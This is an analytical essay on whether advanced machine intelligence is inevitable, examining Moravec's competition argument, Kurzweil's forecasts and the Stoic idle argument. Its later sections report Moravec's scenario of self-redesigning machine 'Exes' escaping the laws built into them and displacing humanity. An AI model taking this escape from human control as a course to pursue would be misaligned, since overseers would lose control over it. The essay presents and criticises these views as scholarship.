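# Is advanced machine intelligence inevitable? Moravec, Kurzweil and the argument from human decisions

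## The dispute and what "inevitable" means

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil are the two best-known defenders of the view that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves, and that nobody's objections will prevent it. Advanced machine intelligence here means artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Moravec made the case at book length in 1988, and engineers, philosophers and historians have argued about it ever since. The argument is partly about computers, economics and politics, and partly about the word "inevitable", which people use for anything from "no law of physics forbids it" to "nothing anyone could do would stop it". People who agree to the weaker claim can easily end up granting the stronger one without noticing.

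Moravec (born 1948) is a roboticist who grew up in Montreal and built his first robot at ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Hans P. Moravec*, he earned his doctorate at Stanford in 1980 with a camera-equipped robot that a large computer steered remotely through cluttered obstacle courses in about five hours. He then joined Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, directed its Mobile Robot Laboratory until 2005, and in 2003 co-founded Seegrid, which makes industrial robots that steer by vision. His two main books are *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (November 1998, though many references give 1999). He thinks nobody can call off the development of advanced machine intelligence, chiefly because those who stop will lose out to their competitors.

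Kurzweil (born 1948), an American inventor and author, reached a much larger public. He wrote *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990), *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). The "singularity" is the point at which machine-driven change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. The writer Vernor Vinge had popularised the term in a 1993 essay, and in the 2005 book Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would come in 2045. He also predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to converse well enough that a judge takes it for a person. His confidence rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology speeds up exponentially because each stage helps build the next.

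In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) credit Moravec with the original work and Kurzweil with popularising it. In their summary, both men predict that computer hardware will improve exponentially, AI will reach the human level, far more intelligent AI will follow soon after, and people will keep up only by merging with machines. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has argued since 2006 that this story borrows its structure from Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, which describe failing bodies and a glorious new creation. The resemblance is a reason to check whether the certainty of the forecast comes from the evidence or from the structure of the story, though a forecast with a religious structure can still be right.

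Opponents answer that such machines will exist only if particular people decide to fund, design and build them, and that those people could decide not to. They add that standing back while rival developers race is also a decision.

### Arrival, date and effects

People in this debate often combine three claims that need separate evidence: that advanced machine intelligence will arrive, that it will arrive by a given date, and that its effects on people are already determined.

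A missed date does not refute the claim that advanced machine intelligence will arrive. If 2045 passes without the event Kurzweil predicted, his admirers can say that he was wrong only about the year. Some of his critics already take roughly that position. Kurzweil treats understanding the brain as a main route to machine intelligence, and the neuroscientist David Linden expects people to understand it fully one day, but not as soon as Kurzweil does. Dates matter even to someone who is sure of the arrival, because ten more years would change who governs, which companies exist and how much anyone knows about controlling such systems.

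The effects of advanced machine intelligence are a separate question, and descriptions of the same author differ on them. Elon University's *Moravec, Hans*, a short profile, describes *Mind Children* as a prediction of the rise of machines and the extinction of humans. Geraci and Robinson say Moravec expected people to exchange their biological bodies for mechanical ones and carry on. Whether those are two different fates depends partly on whether a mind copied into a machine is still the same person. Kurzweil plainly did not think the effects were settled, since he gave advice on how to influence them. He recommended investment in defensive technologies, and he wanted society to strengthen liberty and tolerance because he expected the machines to reflect the values around them.

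A person can also hold the reverse view, that the machine's effects are fixed but its arrival is not. They may believe that a machine far more intelligent than humans would certainly kill us, and for that reason urge everyone not to build it.

### Four senses of "inevitable"

Even scholars who study prophecy use the word loosely. Geraci and Robinson remark in passing that "it was inevitable" when they explain how a conference on apocalyptic belief came to take up AI.

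At its weakest, the claim that advanced machine intelligence is inevitable means only that it is physically possible. Whether everything possible must eventually happen is an old dispute. Cicero reports in *de Fato* ("On Fate", 44 BC; English edition 1914) that the logician Diodorus counted as possible only what is already true or will be true one day. On that definition, everything possible is bound to happen. Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school of philosophy in the third century BC, disagreed, arguing that someone could break a certain jewel even if nobody ever will. Lunar bases are a modern example. Nobody built one in the half-century after the first Moon landing in 1969, though no law of nature stood in the way. Getting from "possible" to "inevitable" requires a further claim about people, that they sooner or later build whatever they can.

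More often a speaker means that arrival is very probable. The trouble with a single probability is that it already contains a guess about what people will decide. Let *c* stand for a course of action, such as racing ahead or halting. The overall probability of arrival is then a sum over all the courses:

P(arrival) = Σ P(*c*) × P(arrival given *c*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees a 95 percent chance that research continues, in which case advanced machine intelligence is 99 percent likely to arrive, and a 5 percent chance that governments halt research, in which case it is 10 percent likely. The forecaster can honestly report an overall probability of about 95 percent (0.9405 plus 0.005), even though halting research would lower the chance of arrival from 99 percent to 10 percent. A reader who sees only the overall figure can't tell whether it is high because the decision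 makes no difference or because the forecaster is fairly sure what people will decide.

A more careful speaker means that arrival is certain *if research continues*, which is close to how the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers have framed their forecasts. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at the AI developer Google DeepMind, gave an example of this reasoning in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. Researchers had the central ideas for training neural networks long before they had much effect, because computing cost too much. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, and it became unlikely that everyone would keep missing the breakthrough. Dafoe saw a "seeming inevitability" about the period in which the discovery falls. The argument is good, but it assumes that computing keeps getting cheaper and that people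 remain free to experiment, and both depend in part on companies and governments.

The strongest meaning is that advanced machine intelligence is certain under every course of action people could realistically take, including those they are unlikely to choose. Only this deserves the name "inevitability claim". In the notation above, it means that P(arrival given *c*) is close to 1 for every realistic *c*.

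The difference matters because only inevitability would make it pointless to deliberate about whether the machines arrive. Deliberating about an outcome means comparing what would happen under each option, which is pointless only if the outcome is the same under all of them. People who know only that the machines are possible, or who think them very likely, still have reason to ask whether to build them. So do people who are sure the machines will come if research continues, because they still have to decide whether it should. Even if the machines were inevitable, people could still deliberate about their timing and effects.

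The definition's meaning depends on two words, "realistically" and "people". If the realistic courses include only what governments have already announced, nearly everything on the current path looks inevitable, but almost nothing does if they include a worldwide agreement next week to give up computers. A sensible list lies somewhere between and includes things that people have done in comparable situations. It should also keep options that people could choose but probably won't. "People" can mean one company or all companies together, and an outcome that no single company can change may still depend on what they all do. An engineer who says "if we don't build it, someone else will" may be right about the engineer's own firm without showing that all firms together couldn't prevent it.

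### Technological determinism, causal determinism and fatalism

Critics often call Moravec and Kurzweil determinists, and sometimes fatalists. These labels cover three separate doctrines, and only some versions of those doctrines support a claim of inevitability.

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change, from a weak form, in which society also influences technology but technical momentum counts for more. Applied to AI, the strong form is an inevitability claim. The weak form allows that society's decisions may alter the course, especially early on, before anyone has invested heavily in one approach. For example, American cities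 that spread out to suit the car are now hard to rebuild for pedestrians, and their planners had more choice in 1900 than in 1960.

In Dafoe's account, writers such as Lewis Mumford, Jacques Ellul and Langdon Winner described technology as a force almost with a will of its own, which Mumford called "the Machine". A later generation of sociologists and historians, the social constructivists, studied the records of how particular inventions came about. They found instead people with competing ideas, many dead ends, and no guarantee that the bicycle or the aeroplane would end up looking as it does. Their successors say that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at about the human level across most intellectual tasks) is not inevitable, and that talking as if it were denies citizens the chance to imagine alternatives. When Dafoe began a doctorate at Cornell hoping to explain long-run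 trends in technology, the department told him that technological determinism was a straw man that no serious person defended.

Dafoe thinks the constructivists overreached, and compares them to scientists who study waves by watching the wind and throwing stones into ponds. If a colleague reports that the water stands highest wherever the Moon is overhead, all over the world, they would be wrong to dismiss the pattern because the colleague cannot explain how the Moon causes it. Close study of single inventions tends to reveal decisions, while study of whole centuries tends to reveal trends that no single decision changed, and both findings can be true. Applied to AI, this suggests that a few people in a few meetings may determine which company builds advanced machine intelligence first, and with what precautions, while whether anyone builds it within a century seems to depend more on long-term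 trends. The evidence is only suggestive, because a long trend shows that nobody has diverted a process so far but leaves open whether anybody seriously tried. The constructivists' sympathizers should take seriously Dafoe's practical warning that people who want to steer history waste their effort if they push where the system pushes back equally hard.

Causal determinism is a much broader doctrine and is not specifically about technology. It holds that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. Whether it is true remains an open question in physics and philosophy, but the answer hardly matters to this dispute because the doctrine applies equally to every possible history. If it is true, the earlier state of the world fixed whatever governments do in 2030, whether they ban advanced AI or not. The claim that everything has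 causes therefore does not imply that those causes will lead to advanced AI.

Causal determinism does not make the future knowable either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism from predictability. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until no real observer could compute the result, even if every step follows strictly from the one before. Conversely, parts of a world that ran partly on chance could be easy to predict. A smooth curve on a chart of computer prices is therefore evidence that prices have been predictable so far, but not that human choices no longer affect them.

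Fatalism is the thesis that some or all events will happen no matter what anyone does. Fatalists traditionally attributed this to the gods, to the gods' foreknowledge, or to a purpose built into the universe. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Fatalism* (2002), instead defines it as the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do, and lists logic, God and causal determinism as the usual grounds for it. An inevitability claim about AI is fatalism of the first kind, confined to a single event. Calling it fatalism does not refute it, because some events really do happen no matter what anyone does. But a modern fatalist cannot appeal to the gods, and has to name an ordinary process that would bring the event about whatever people did. Moravec names competition, and Kurzweil names the law of accelerating returns.

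### The idle argument

People slide from causal determinism into fatalism so easily that ancient philosophers had a name for the slide. They called it the idle argument, or the lazy argument, because anyone who believed it would never do anything. In the version that Cicero preserves, it concerns a sick man wondering whether to call a doctor:

1. If fate has it that he will recover, he will recover whether or not he calls a doctor.
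2. If fate has it that he will not recover, he will not recover whether or not he calls a doctor.
3. Fate has it one way or the other.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

Cicero notes that one can leave out fate and say instead that it has been true from all eternity either that the man will recover or that he will not. The same conclusion seems to follow.

The mistake lies in the words "whether or not". "The man will recover" describes what will happen. "The man will recover whether or not he calls a doctor" also covers the case where he doesn't call one, which may never happen. The first claim can be true and the second false, for example if he recovers because he calls the doctor and would have died otherwise.

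Chrysippus made the point by distinguishing simple outcomes, which come about whatever anyone does, from conjoined outcomes, which are fated only together with something else. Laius cannot be fated to father Oedipus whether or not he sleeps with his wife, and Milo cannot be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. In the same way, the patient's recovery and his call to the doctor are, in Chrysippus's word, co-fated. The call still produces the recovery, even though it has causes of its own, perhaps reaching back to the beginning of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* extends this to deliberation. Prior causes may have bound a woman to accept a job after thinking it over, but her thinking was one of the causes of her decision, so it does not follow that she would have accepted without it.

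Cicero's example of a simple outcome is "Socrates will die on this day". O'Keefe (2024) points out in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* that this is a poor example, because the day depends on what Socrates does. "Socrates will die some day" is a simple outcome. People make the same mistake when they go from "the machines will come eventually" to "the machines will come by 2045, and there's nothing to be done about it".

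Not everyone accepted the reply. Carneades, a sceptic who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, argued that if prior causes fix everything, then nothing is in our power; but some things plainly are, so prior causes do not fix everything. His objection concerns freedom, and whether a person whose choice had to happen really chose. It does not challenge Chrysippus's narrower point, since Carneades too thought that the patient recovers because of the treatment. More recently, *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) has defended one later version of the idle argument as a real difficulty for the Stoics, while conceding that many of Alexander's other attacks on them fail. The Stoic theory of fate as a whole is therefore open to dispute, but judging claims about AI requires only the narrower point that an event can have a complete set of causes and still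 depend on a decision, because the decision is one of those causes.

Advanced machine intelligence is a conjoined outcome in one respect, since it will come about only if someone builds it. Moravec and Kurzweil never thought otherwise. Their argument needs the subtler claim that whoever drops out, somebody else will take up the work, so that someone builds it on every realistic path, even though no particular laboratory does so on all of them. A Stoic image fits this claim rather well. A dog tied to a moving cart arrives at the same place whether it trots along willingly or is dragged. (Chrysippus probably did not mean that human choices have no effect on outcomes, though the image invites that reading.) Anyone who says that humanity is in the dog's position needs to explain what would ensure that others take up the work.

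### Four hard cases

A solar eclipse meets the strictest definition of "inevitable". Nothing anyone could do would prevent it or shift it by a minute, and astronomers can predict when it will happen. Aristotle listed the motions of the heavens, along with mathematical truths and the past, among the things that nobody deliberates about. People still control part of an eclipse's effect, because they decide whether to look at the Sun without protection.

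The next large earthquake in California is just as unavoidable and much harder to date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in explaining Carneades, observes that knowing one would strike a year from now would require knowing the present state of the faults, the pressure between them and how faults behave. The causes may already be in place even if no one can identify them. So an event can be both inevitable and unpredictable, and repeated failures to predict its date do not refute the claim that it will happen. Even if the earthquake is inevitable, the number of people it kills depends heavily on how they have built their houses.

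People may expect a stock market crash as widely as they expect the eclipse, but their expectation can cause the crash. Investors who expect prices to collapse next month sell this week, and their selling brings on the collapse earlier than anyone forecast. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the classic example, which Jedlička gives, customers who believe that their bank is about to fail withdraw their savings, and it fails even if its accounts were sound. The failure was not certain under every course of action, since a credible promise to guarantee the deposits might have stopped the run. Agreement among experts that something is coming is therefore weak evidence of inevitability when those experts, or the people who listen to them, are the ones who would bring it about. A developer who is convinced that rivals will build advanced AI regardless has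 a reason to hurry, and each one who hurries strengthens the same belief in the others. Jedlička notes that expectation can also work against an outcome, because people who dread it organise to oppose it.

The closest comparison to the case Moravec has in mind is a war that no government wants. Two governments both prefer peace, but each wants its army ready in case the other attacks. One mobilises as a precaution. The other cannot tell whether this is a precaution or preparation for an attack, so it mobilises as well, and within weeks they are at war. Neither government could have ensured peace by holding back alone, but the two together could have. The war seemed unavoidable to each government, and perhaps it was for either one acting alone.

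Historians of technology have a saying that a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Jedlička, who takes the image from the historian Alex Roland, finds two human decisions in it, one to invent the technology and another to adopt it. Dafoe's retort, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, was that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Both descriptions are accurate, at different scales. The pressure on each government is real, but it comes entirely from what other governments do or might do. It would ease if they could all hold back and each could see that the others were doing so. Whether they could is a factual question about treaties, inspection and trust that defining terms can't settle.

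### What to ask of an inevitability claim

Someone who hears that advanced machine intelligence is inevitable should ask what exactly is inevitable, by when, and under which choices.

The "what" might be a computer with the raw processing power of a brain, AGI, superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field), or a particular fate for humanity. Evidence that computers keep getting faster strongly supports predictions about processing power but only weakly supports predictions about humanity's fate, and writers in this field often move from one to the other within a page.

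The time frame matters because a claim without a deadline can never turn out false. "Eventually" is also of little use to a government deciding what to permit this decade, because an outcome that is certain within five hundred years may be avoidable within fifty.

Anyone who calls advanced machine intelligence inevitable should be able to list the choices they considered, including a determined attempt to stop, say who would have to take part in each, and explain why the machines would arrive anyway. Moravec's explanation was that even if some people stopped, others would not. This is the right kind of explanation, and it can be true or false.

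## Moravec's argument from competition and survival

Moravec set out his case while still a graduate student, in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), an essay on robots and space colonies. He estimated when computers would be powerful enough to match a human brain, and then asked why anyone would let that happen. The two parts are independent. Competition could still push people to build the machines if his dates were badly wrong, and accurate dates wouldn't show that the machines were inevitable if people could simply agree to stop.

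### The hardware forecast of 1978

Brains and computers work differently, so Moravec needed a unit that fits both, and he chose unpredictability. A rock never does anything unexpected and so computes nothing, while a bee might do many things next and computes a lot. If a device can move to any of *N* states with equal probability, and takes *t* seconds to do it, its computing power is

power = log₂(*N*) / *t* bits per second

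Many AI researchers at the time used the PDP-10, a computer that carried out a million instructions per second. Each instruction combined one of 2⁵ commands with one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, giving 2²⁷ possibilities. That is 27 bits per instruction, or 27 million bits per second. Moravec lowered this to about 10 million, mainly because different instructions can lead to the same result. For the brain, he assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to change state a thousand times per second, which comes to 40 trillion bits per second. This is four million times the computer's figure. Moravec called it about a million times, which is reasonable given how rough the estimates are.

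Moravec checked the ratio against vision. A PDP-10 took about two minutes to perform one simple retina-like operation on an image, and he estimated that the brain's visual cortex does the equivalent of 10,000 a second. He concluded that computers were 100,000 times too slow at vision. Since the visual cortex is about a tenth of the brain, this agreed with a millionfold gap overall. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Moravec converted 10,000 operations a second to 3 million an hour, when the correct figure is 36 million. In an earlier version, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he had reached the same 100,000 by a different route, starting from 1.6 million and dividing by ten because a computer is more versatile than an optic nerve.

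The price followed easily. Ten million dollars bought a scientific computer more than 100 times as fast as a PDP-10, so a million PDP-10s' worth of computing meant 10,000 such machines, at a total of 100 billion dollars. Moravec called this "an offer easily refused". But the cost of computing had fallen tenfold every five years since the 1950s. If that continued, the price after *t* years would be

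price = $100 billion × 10^(−*t*/5)

and after twenty years it would be 10 million dollars. He thought that special-purpose circuits could cut it further over the same period, to about a year's salary.

A powerful computer still needs the right program, and here Moravec turned to evolution. High intelligence has evolved several times, in octopuses and birds as well as in mammals, so it can't depend on one freak accident. He also drew a timetable from the fossil record. Each step from the first neuron to the worm, from the worm to early vertebrates, and from those vertebrates to us took roughly 300 million years. Engineers had electronic switches by 1920, computers by 1950 and "semi-intelligent machines" by 1980, so he reasoned that truly smart machines ought to follow by 2010. The point about repeated evolution is good, but it supports only the weakest sense of "inevitable", that such machines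 are possible. The timetable is a much worse argument, because Moravec picked the milestones himself and gave no reason why thirty years of engineering should keep matching 300 million years of evolution.

### Later estimates and four generations of robots

Moravec has been cheerful about his early mistakes. In 1976 he imagined machines that would think as well as people within ten years, and at the price of a pocket calculator fifteen years after that. In *Superhumanism* (1995), an interview for *Wired* by the science fiction writer Charles Platt, he said he had been overoptimistic in the 1970s. He had since collected about 100 data points on past computers and redone his calculations. In *Mind Children* (1988) he put the brain at ten trillion operations per second. He expected supercomputers costing $10 million to reach that speed before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach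 it by 2030.

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), ten times his figure from ten years earlier. He again started from the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. He had used the same figure for the retina in 1993, but he now treated the brain as equivalent to 100,000 retinas instead of 10,000. His predicted date hardly changed, and he still expected home computers to have this power before 2030. If computers double in power every year, as he believed they were doing by the late 1990s, a tenfold error in the estimate changes the date by a little over three years.

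Much larger errors in Moravec's hardware estimate are possible. Vinge's 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* described a 1992 workshop where most participants accepted Moravec's range of ten to forty years for hardware to equal the brain. A minority suspected that a single neuron does far more computing than generally believed, which might leave that year's computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power grew tenfold every five years, closing that gap would take fifty years, provided the growth lasted that long. Vinge thought it wouldn't in that case, because engineers would be unable to automate the design of increasingly complex chips. Roger Penrose, a mathematician who reviewed *Mind Children* for The New York Review of Books, challenged the assumption that all thinking is computation. He argued that Moravec's conclusion seems forced on us only if we accept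 that assumption. If it's false, faster computers may never be enough.

Moravec expected the programs to come from robotics, as engineers gave machines abilities in roughly the order animals acquired them. In *The Age of Robots* (1993) he forecast four generations of "universal robot", a machine that does many jobs by running different programs.

| Generation | Period | MIPS | Compared with | New ability |
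|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Gets about and handles objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Rehearses tasks in a simulated world |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasons and understands language |

A first-generation robot that gets stuck in a cramped kitchen needs new software. A second-generation robot makes several false starts and then finds a way round. A third-generation robot practises in simulation, so it usually succeeds at the first physical attempt. If a fourth-generation robot is told that the bath is running, it works out that the bath will overflow and goes to turn off the tap.

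The computing figures are only loosely tied to the dates. Three million MIPS is less than a third of what the same essay gives for a human brain. A year later, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec raised the three million tenfold but kept the same decade. The dates slipped too. In a later talk, *Robots*, he expected robots to match the larger mammals by 2030. He was more accurate about the order in which abilities would arrive. In the 1998 paper he compared computing power to a flood that had covered the lowlands of arithmetic and was reaching the foothills of chess and theorem proving, with hand-eye coordination and social interaction among the last peaks. In 2026 AI is still far better at proving theorems than at housework, though its fluent conversation came earlier than the comparison implied.

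Moravec's history of AI shows how much budgets matter. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but the typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because researchers had less money for machines. According to his chapter summary, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, American defence funding after Sputnik gave researchers in the 1960s access to 10-million-dollar supercomputers. By the early 1980s they were using 100,000-dollar minicomputers, and by the end of that decade 10,000-dollar workstations. If he is right that computing power sets the pace of progress, decisions about research budgets held AI back for thirty years.

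The economist Robin Hanson, commenting on the 1998 paper, asked whether AI research could then have sped up by giving its computers to a few researchers and firing the rest. Moravec replied that giving everyone's machines to 1 percent of the sites would have gained about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 percent. So budgets and politics could greatly speed up or delay AI. Computing kept growing anyway, because banks, shops and weapons laboratories were buying computers for their own reasons, and AI researchers caught up quickly once the price had fallen far enough. This suggests that if only AI research were halted, computing power, its main ingredient, would still get cheaper every year.

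### The answer to "why not delay?"

Halfway through the 1978 essay, after predicting that intelligent machines would outclass people, Moravec asked why we should "rush headlong" towards them when any sane person, it would seem, would delay as long as possible. His two-paragraph answer rests on four premises, each of which supports a different conclusion.

1. Societies and economies face selection just as organisms do. Failing ones die out, and those that can keep up the fastest expansion eventually dominate. So the societies of the future will have whatever traits help a society to expand, whether or not anyone likes those traits.
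2. Automation makes a society richer, and so better able to survive hard times and to grow in good ones. So automation is one of those traits.
3. If the United States halted technological development alone, it would soon fall to Soviet arms or to the economic success of its trading partners, and the ideals behind its decision would stop mattering to the world. So no country gains by stopping alone.
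4. If the whole human race gave up progress, then sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster would destroy it. So humanity ought not to stop.

None of these conclusions rules out a decision by humanity to stop. Moravec dealt with that possibility briefly, calling a worldwide halt an "evil and unlikely miracle". In the notation for an inevitability claim, he thought that P(arrival given *c*) is close to 1 for every course *c* on which somebody continues development, and that a course on which nobody does is extremely improbable. Together, these views imply a high overall probability of arrival. They imply inevitability only if a worldwide halt is too far-fetched to count as a realistic option, which his critics deny.

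Moravec's confidence varied over the years. He told Platt in 1995 that people like himself were "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", yet in the same conversation he rated his projection as only "at least 50 percent probable". That projection covered much more than the machines' arrival, including what they would do afterwards. At a Stanford symposium in 2000, in a talk transcribed as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100*, he put the chance of stopping such technologies at "essentially zero", because the work needs no special materials and can be done on a small scale, and because every small improvement lets one company grow at another's expense. If the first reason is false for AI, because the leading systems need scarce and conspicuous hardware, his argument depends mostly on the second.

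### Does selection leave any choice?

A society that refuses a technology loses ground only to one that adopts it, so if every society refused, there would be no adopters for selection to favour. The first premise therefore can't show that a joint halt is impossible, since a joint halt would remove the condition the premise depends on. Moravec's best reply is that one defector is enough to restore that condition. The longer everyone else holds back, the more the first defector stands to gain. How serious this is depends on how soon the others would notice and what they could do about it, and we can't judge either from the analogy with evolution.

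Selection also takes time, and "sooner or later" sets no limit on how long. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec mentions the Amish, who have lived for generations in what he calls a comfortable imitation of an earlier period. A defender of Moravec can answer that the Amish live inside an industrial country whose army protects them, and that the argument requires only one builder anywhere. The second answer is stronger, because even if a hundred societies survived without advanced AI, another could still build it.

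The selection argument is at its best when it concerns small steps. Nobody has to want superhuman machines. In the account Moravec gave Platt, people buy a housecleaning robot, then upgrade to one that learns, then to one that talks like a friend, and each purchase is voluntary and sensible. Companies face the same sequence under more pressure. In the Stanford talk he recalled a slogan from American industry in the late 1980s, when Japanese manufacturers were winning: "Either automate, emigrate, or evaporate." A firm that gains market share this year from a slightly better machine has a reason to buy it whatever it thinks of 2040. (Dafoe has since given a more careful version of competitive selection.)

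Moravec's prediction of how the competition ends weakens his argument that competition will drive societies to automate. In his 1976 essay, he argues that the humans in a mixed society eventually become a "parasitic drag". Communities with more machines per person expand faster, until the ratio of people to machines approaches zero. If he is right, selection rewards a society for automating until the people who chose to automate can no longer compete. Ordinary labour-saving machines give a government no reason to stop automating, but this prospect would, even if neighbouring rivals continued. Being overtaken by a neighbour's machines might be no worse for a society than being overtaken by its own.

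Moravec could reply that people would keep going because the gains come early and the losses late, and because they couldn't tell which step was the last safe one. People do behave this way in many arms races. But then the arrival of advanced machine intelligence depends on people failing to see where they are heading or failing to agree about it, and better forecasts could change both. His other reply was that he didn't regard being replaced by machines as a loss.

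On the second premise, few people doubt that automation has made countries richer and better armed, but Moravec qualifies this in *The Age of Robots*. As robots take over farming and manufacturing, those industries no longer employ the workers who used to buy everyone else's services. Money accumulates in the robot industries, and in the "ridiculous extreme" robots fill warehouses with goods that nobody can afford. Automation enriches a whole society only if its institutions redistribute the money, so selection would favour countries that both automate and redistribute. The premise still holds, but it depends more on politics than the two paragraphs of 1978 suggest.

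### Stopping alone

The third premise concerns a halt to all technological development, which some Americans were demanding in the 1970s. A country that gave up every kind of progress would plainly suffer, but one that gave up only the most advanced AI, and kept its other industries, laboratories and weapons, would lose much less at first. Its later losses would depend on how much a country's general strength comes to depend on AI. Moravec would say that it will depend on AI almost entirely once machines can do any job, and he is right if machines do become that capable. Until then, a country could hold back from advanced AI for longer than the word "soon" implies, and the leading country could hold back the longest.

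The Soviet Union, one of the two threats Moravec named, dissolved within thirteen years. His argument still applies because other rivals took its place, but rivals are particular governments, and they sometimes collapse, become allies or sign treaties.

Even if the premise is entirely true, it applies only to a country that stops alone. Each country could still gain from an agreement with the others, just as the two governments that mobilise for a war neither wants could. Moravec did not discuss this possibility in 1978.

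### Stopping together

The fourth premise is really a claim about probability, and the mathematics is on Moravec's side. Suppose that natural disasters have the same small chance *p* of destroying humanity every year. The chance of surviving *n* years is then

P(survival) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

which sinks towards zero as *n* grows, however small *p* is. The only escape is to make the yearly risk shrink, and to make it shrink fast. Yearly risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on leave an even chance of surviving for ever. Risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on leave none, although they too dwindle towards nothing. Moravec's remark that a culture growing fast enough has "a finite chance of surviving forever" is correct in this sense, as long as growth really does bring the risk down that quickly.

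But he had asked about delay, and the calculation for delay is quite different. Take an invented risk of one in a million per year. A permanent halt is then fatal in the end, while a halt of one century costs about one chance in ten thousand. A century spent learning how to control the machines would be worth that price if it cut the danger from them by more than one in ten thousand, and people who worry about advanced AI think the danger is far larger. In 1976 Moravec had condemned slowing down as well, calling any attempt to hobble the growth of machine culture an "almost certain recipe for long term suicide". Over a million years he may be right. Over a hundred, most of his list hardly registers. (The Sun, which he feared might go nova, is not the kind of star that does.)

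Unlike the other dangers, the virus could come in any year. At the Stanford symposium Moravec pointed out that people now have ways of dealing with disease that they lacked during the plagues, and he expected the world to mobilise against new threats in the same way. This is a good argument for medicine, and it would also be one for superhuman machines if nothing less could deal with the dangers. But a society might learn to deflect asteroids and make vaccines with narrower tools.

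The disasters threaten human beings, but Moravec's remedy is a civilisation of machines, which he expected to "explode into the universe", leaving us behind. He counted this as survival because the machines would carry our culture, "our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny". For readers who wanted to come along in person, he described an operation in which a robot surgeon models a clump of about 100 neurons in a conscious patient's brain and connects the simulation in place of the clump. The patient presses a button to switch between the two and feels no difference. The surgeon then removes the clump and moves on to the next, until the whole mind is running on a computer. Anyone who doubts that the patient survives this, or who cares about the people who would refuse it, faces a worse choice than the fourth premise suggests, between extinction at some remote date and displacement within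 a few generations.

Regardless of these points, Moravec's premise is a reason not to stop developing machine intelligence, and people need such a reason only if they could stop. The premise could make advanced machine intelligence more likely by persuading them, but they would have to accept it and care more about dangers hundreds of thousands of years away than about those their grandchildren may face. Governments have rarely planned that far ahead.

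### Laws for the robots

After arguing that nobody will stop the machines, Moravec wrote at length about how people should govern them. In *The Age of Robots*, voters in the mid-21st century tax the fully automated companies and use the proceeds to pay themselves pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age to birth. He credits James Albus, an American automation engineer, with an alternative in which every citizen owns shares in trusts that own the robot industries. Robots never get the vote, and Moravec sees nothing wrong with this because an engineer can build a robot that enjoys serving.

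Moravec also proposed that voters have the whole body of corporate law, including human rights, built into the motives of each company's controlling software, on the model of Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics. "Police" clauses would lead law-abiding companies to act together against outlaws, and antitrust clauses would make an overgrown company split itself up. People could become powerful machines only by giving up their legal standing as humans, including their pension and their vote, and leaving Earth with a severance payment. When Platt objected that the system looked unstable, Moravec agreed, saying, "Everything will depend on the way in which we create it." He thought writing these laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did.

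Moravec compared himself to a mosquito pushing a boulder, yet he thought the best minds of the 21st century should devote themselves to steering it. He treated the arrival of advanced machine intelligence as settled and much of the aftermath as a matter of choice. In *Mind Children*, he also imagines humanity "swept away by the tide of cultural change", but ends by urging people to choose goals and guide an evolution that has been blind until now.

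Competition also limits these choices, and Moravec expected the voters' control, though real, to be temporary. In *The Age of Robots*, communities that tax too heavily drive the companies away, and poorer countries attract them with lower rates. Space is the larger limit. Companies move dangerous research to the asteroids, and when some parent firms fail, their laboratories are left with no taxes to pay and nobody to supervise them. Together with the emigrants who were once human, these laboratories become what Moravec calls "Exes". They redesign themselves as they please, the built-in laws fade, and those that fall behind are likely to be eaten. He told Platt that once such machines took an interest in Earth, he didn't think humanity would last long.

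This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the argument of 1978. If voters in many countries can write laws into every robot company on Earth, and get the companies to enforce those laws on one another, then they can co-operate on a scale that Moravec had called a miracle. It is unclear why the same voters couldn't forbid certain machines in the first place. The best answer is that a tax or a safety rule leaves a company with a profit while a ban leaves it with none, so companies are much more tempted to break a ban. That is plausible, but the difference is one of degree. It implies that how far people can restrain AI depends on how much they give up by doing so, which they can influence.

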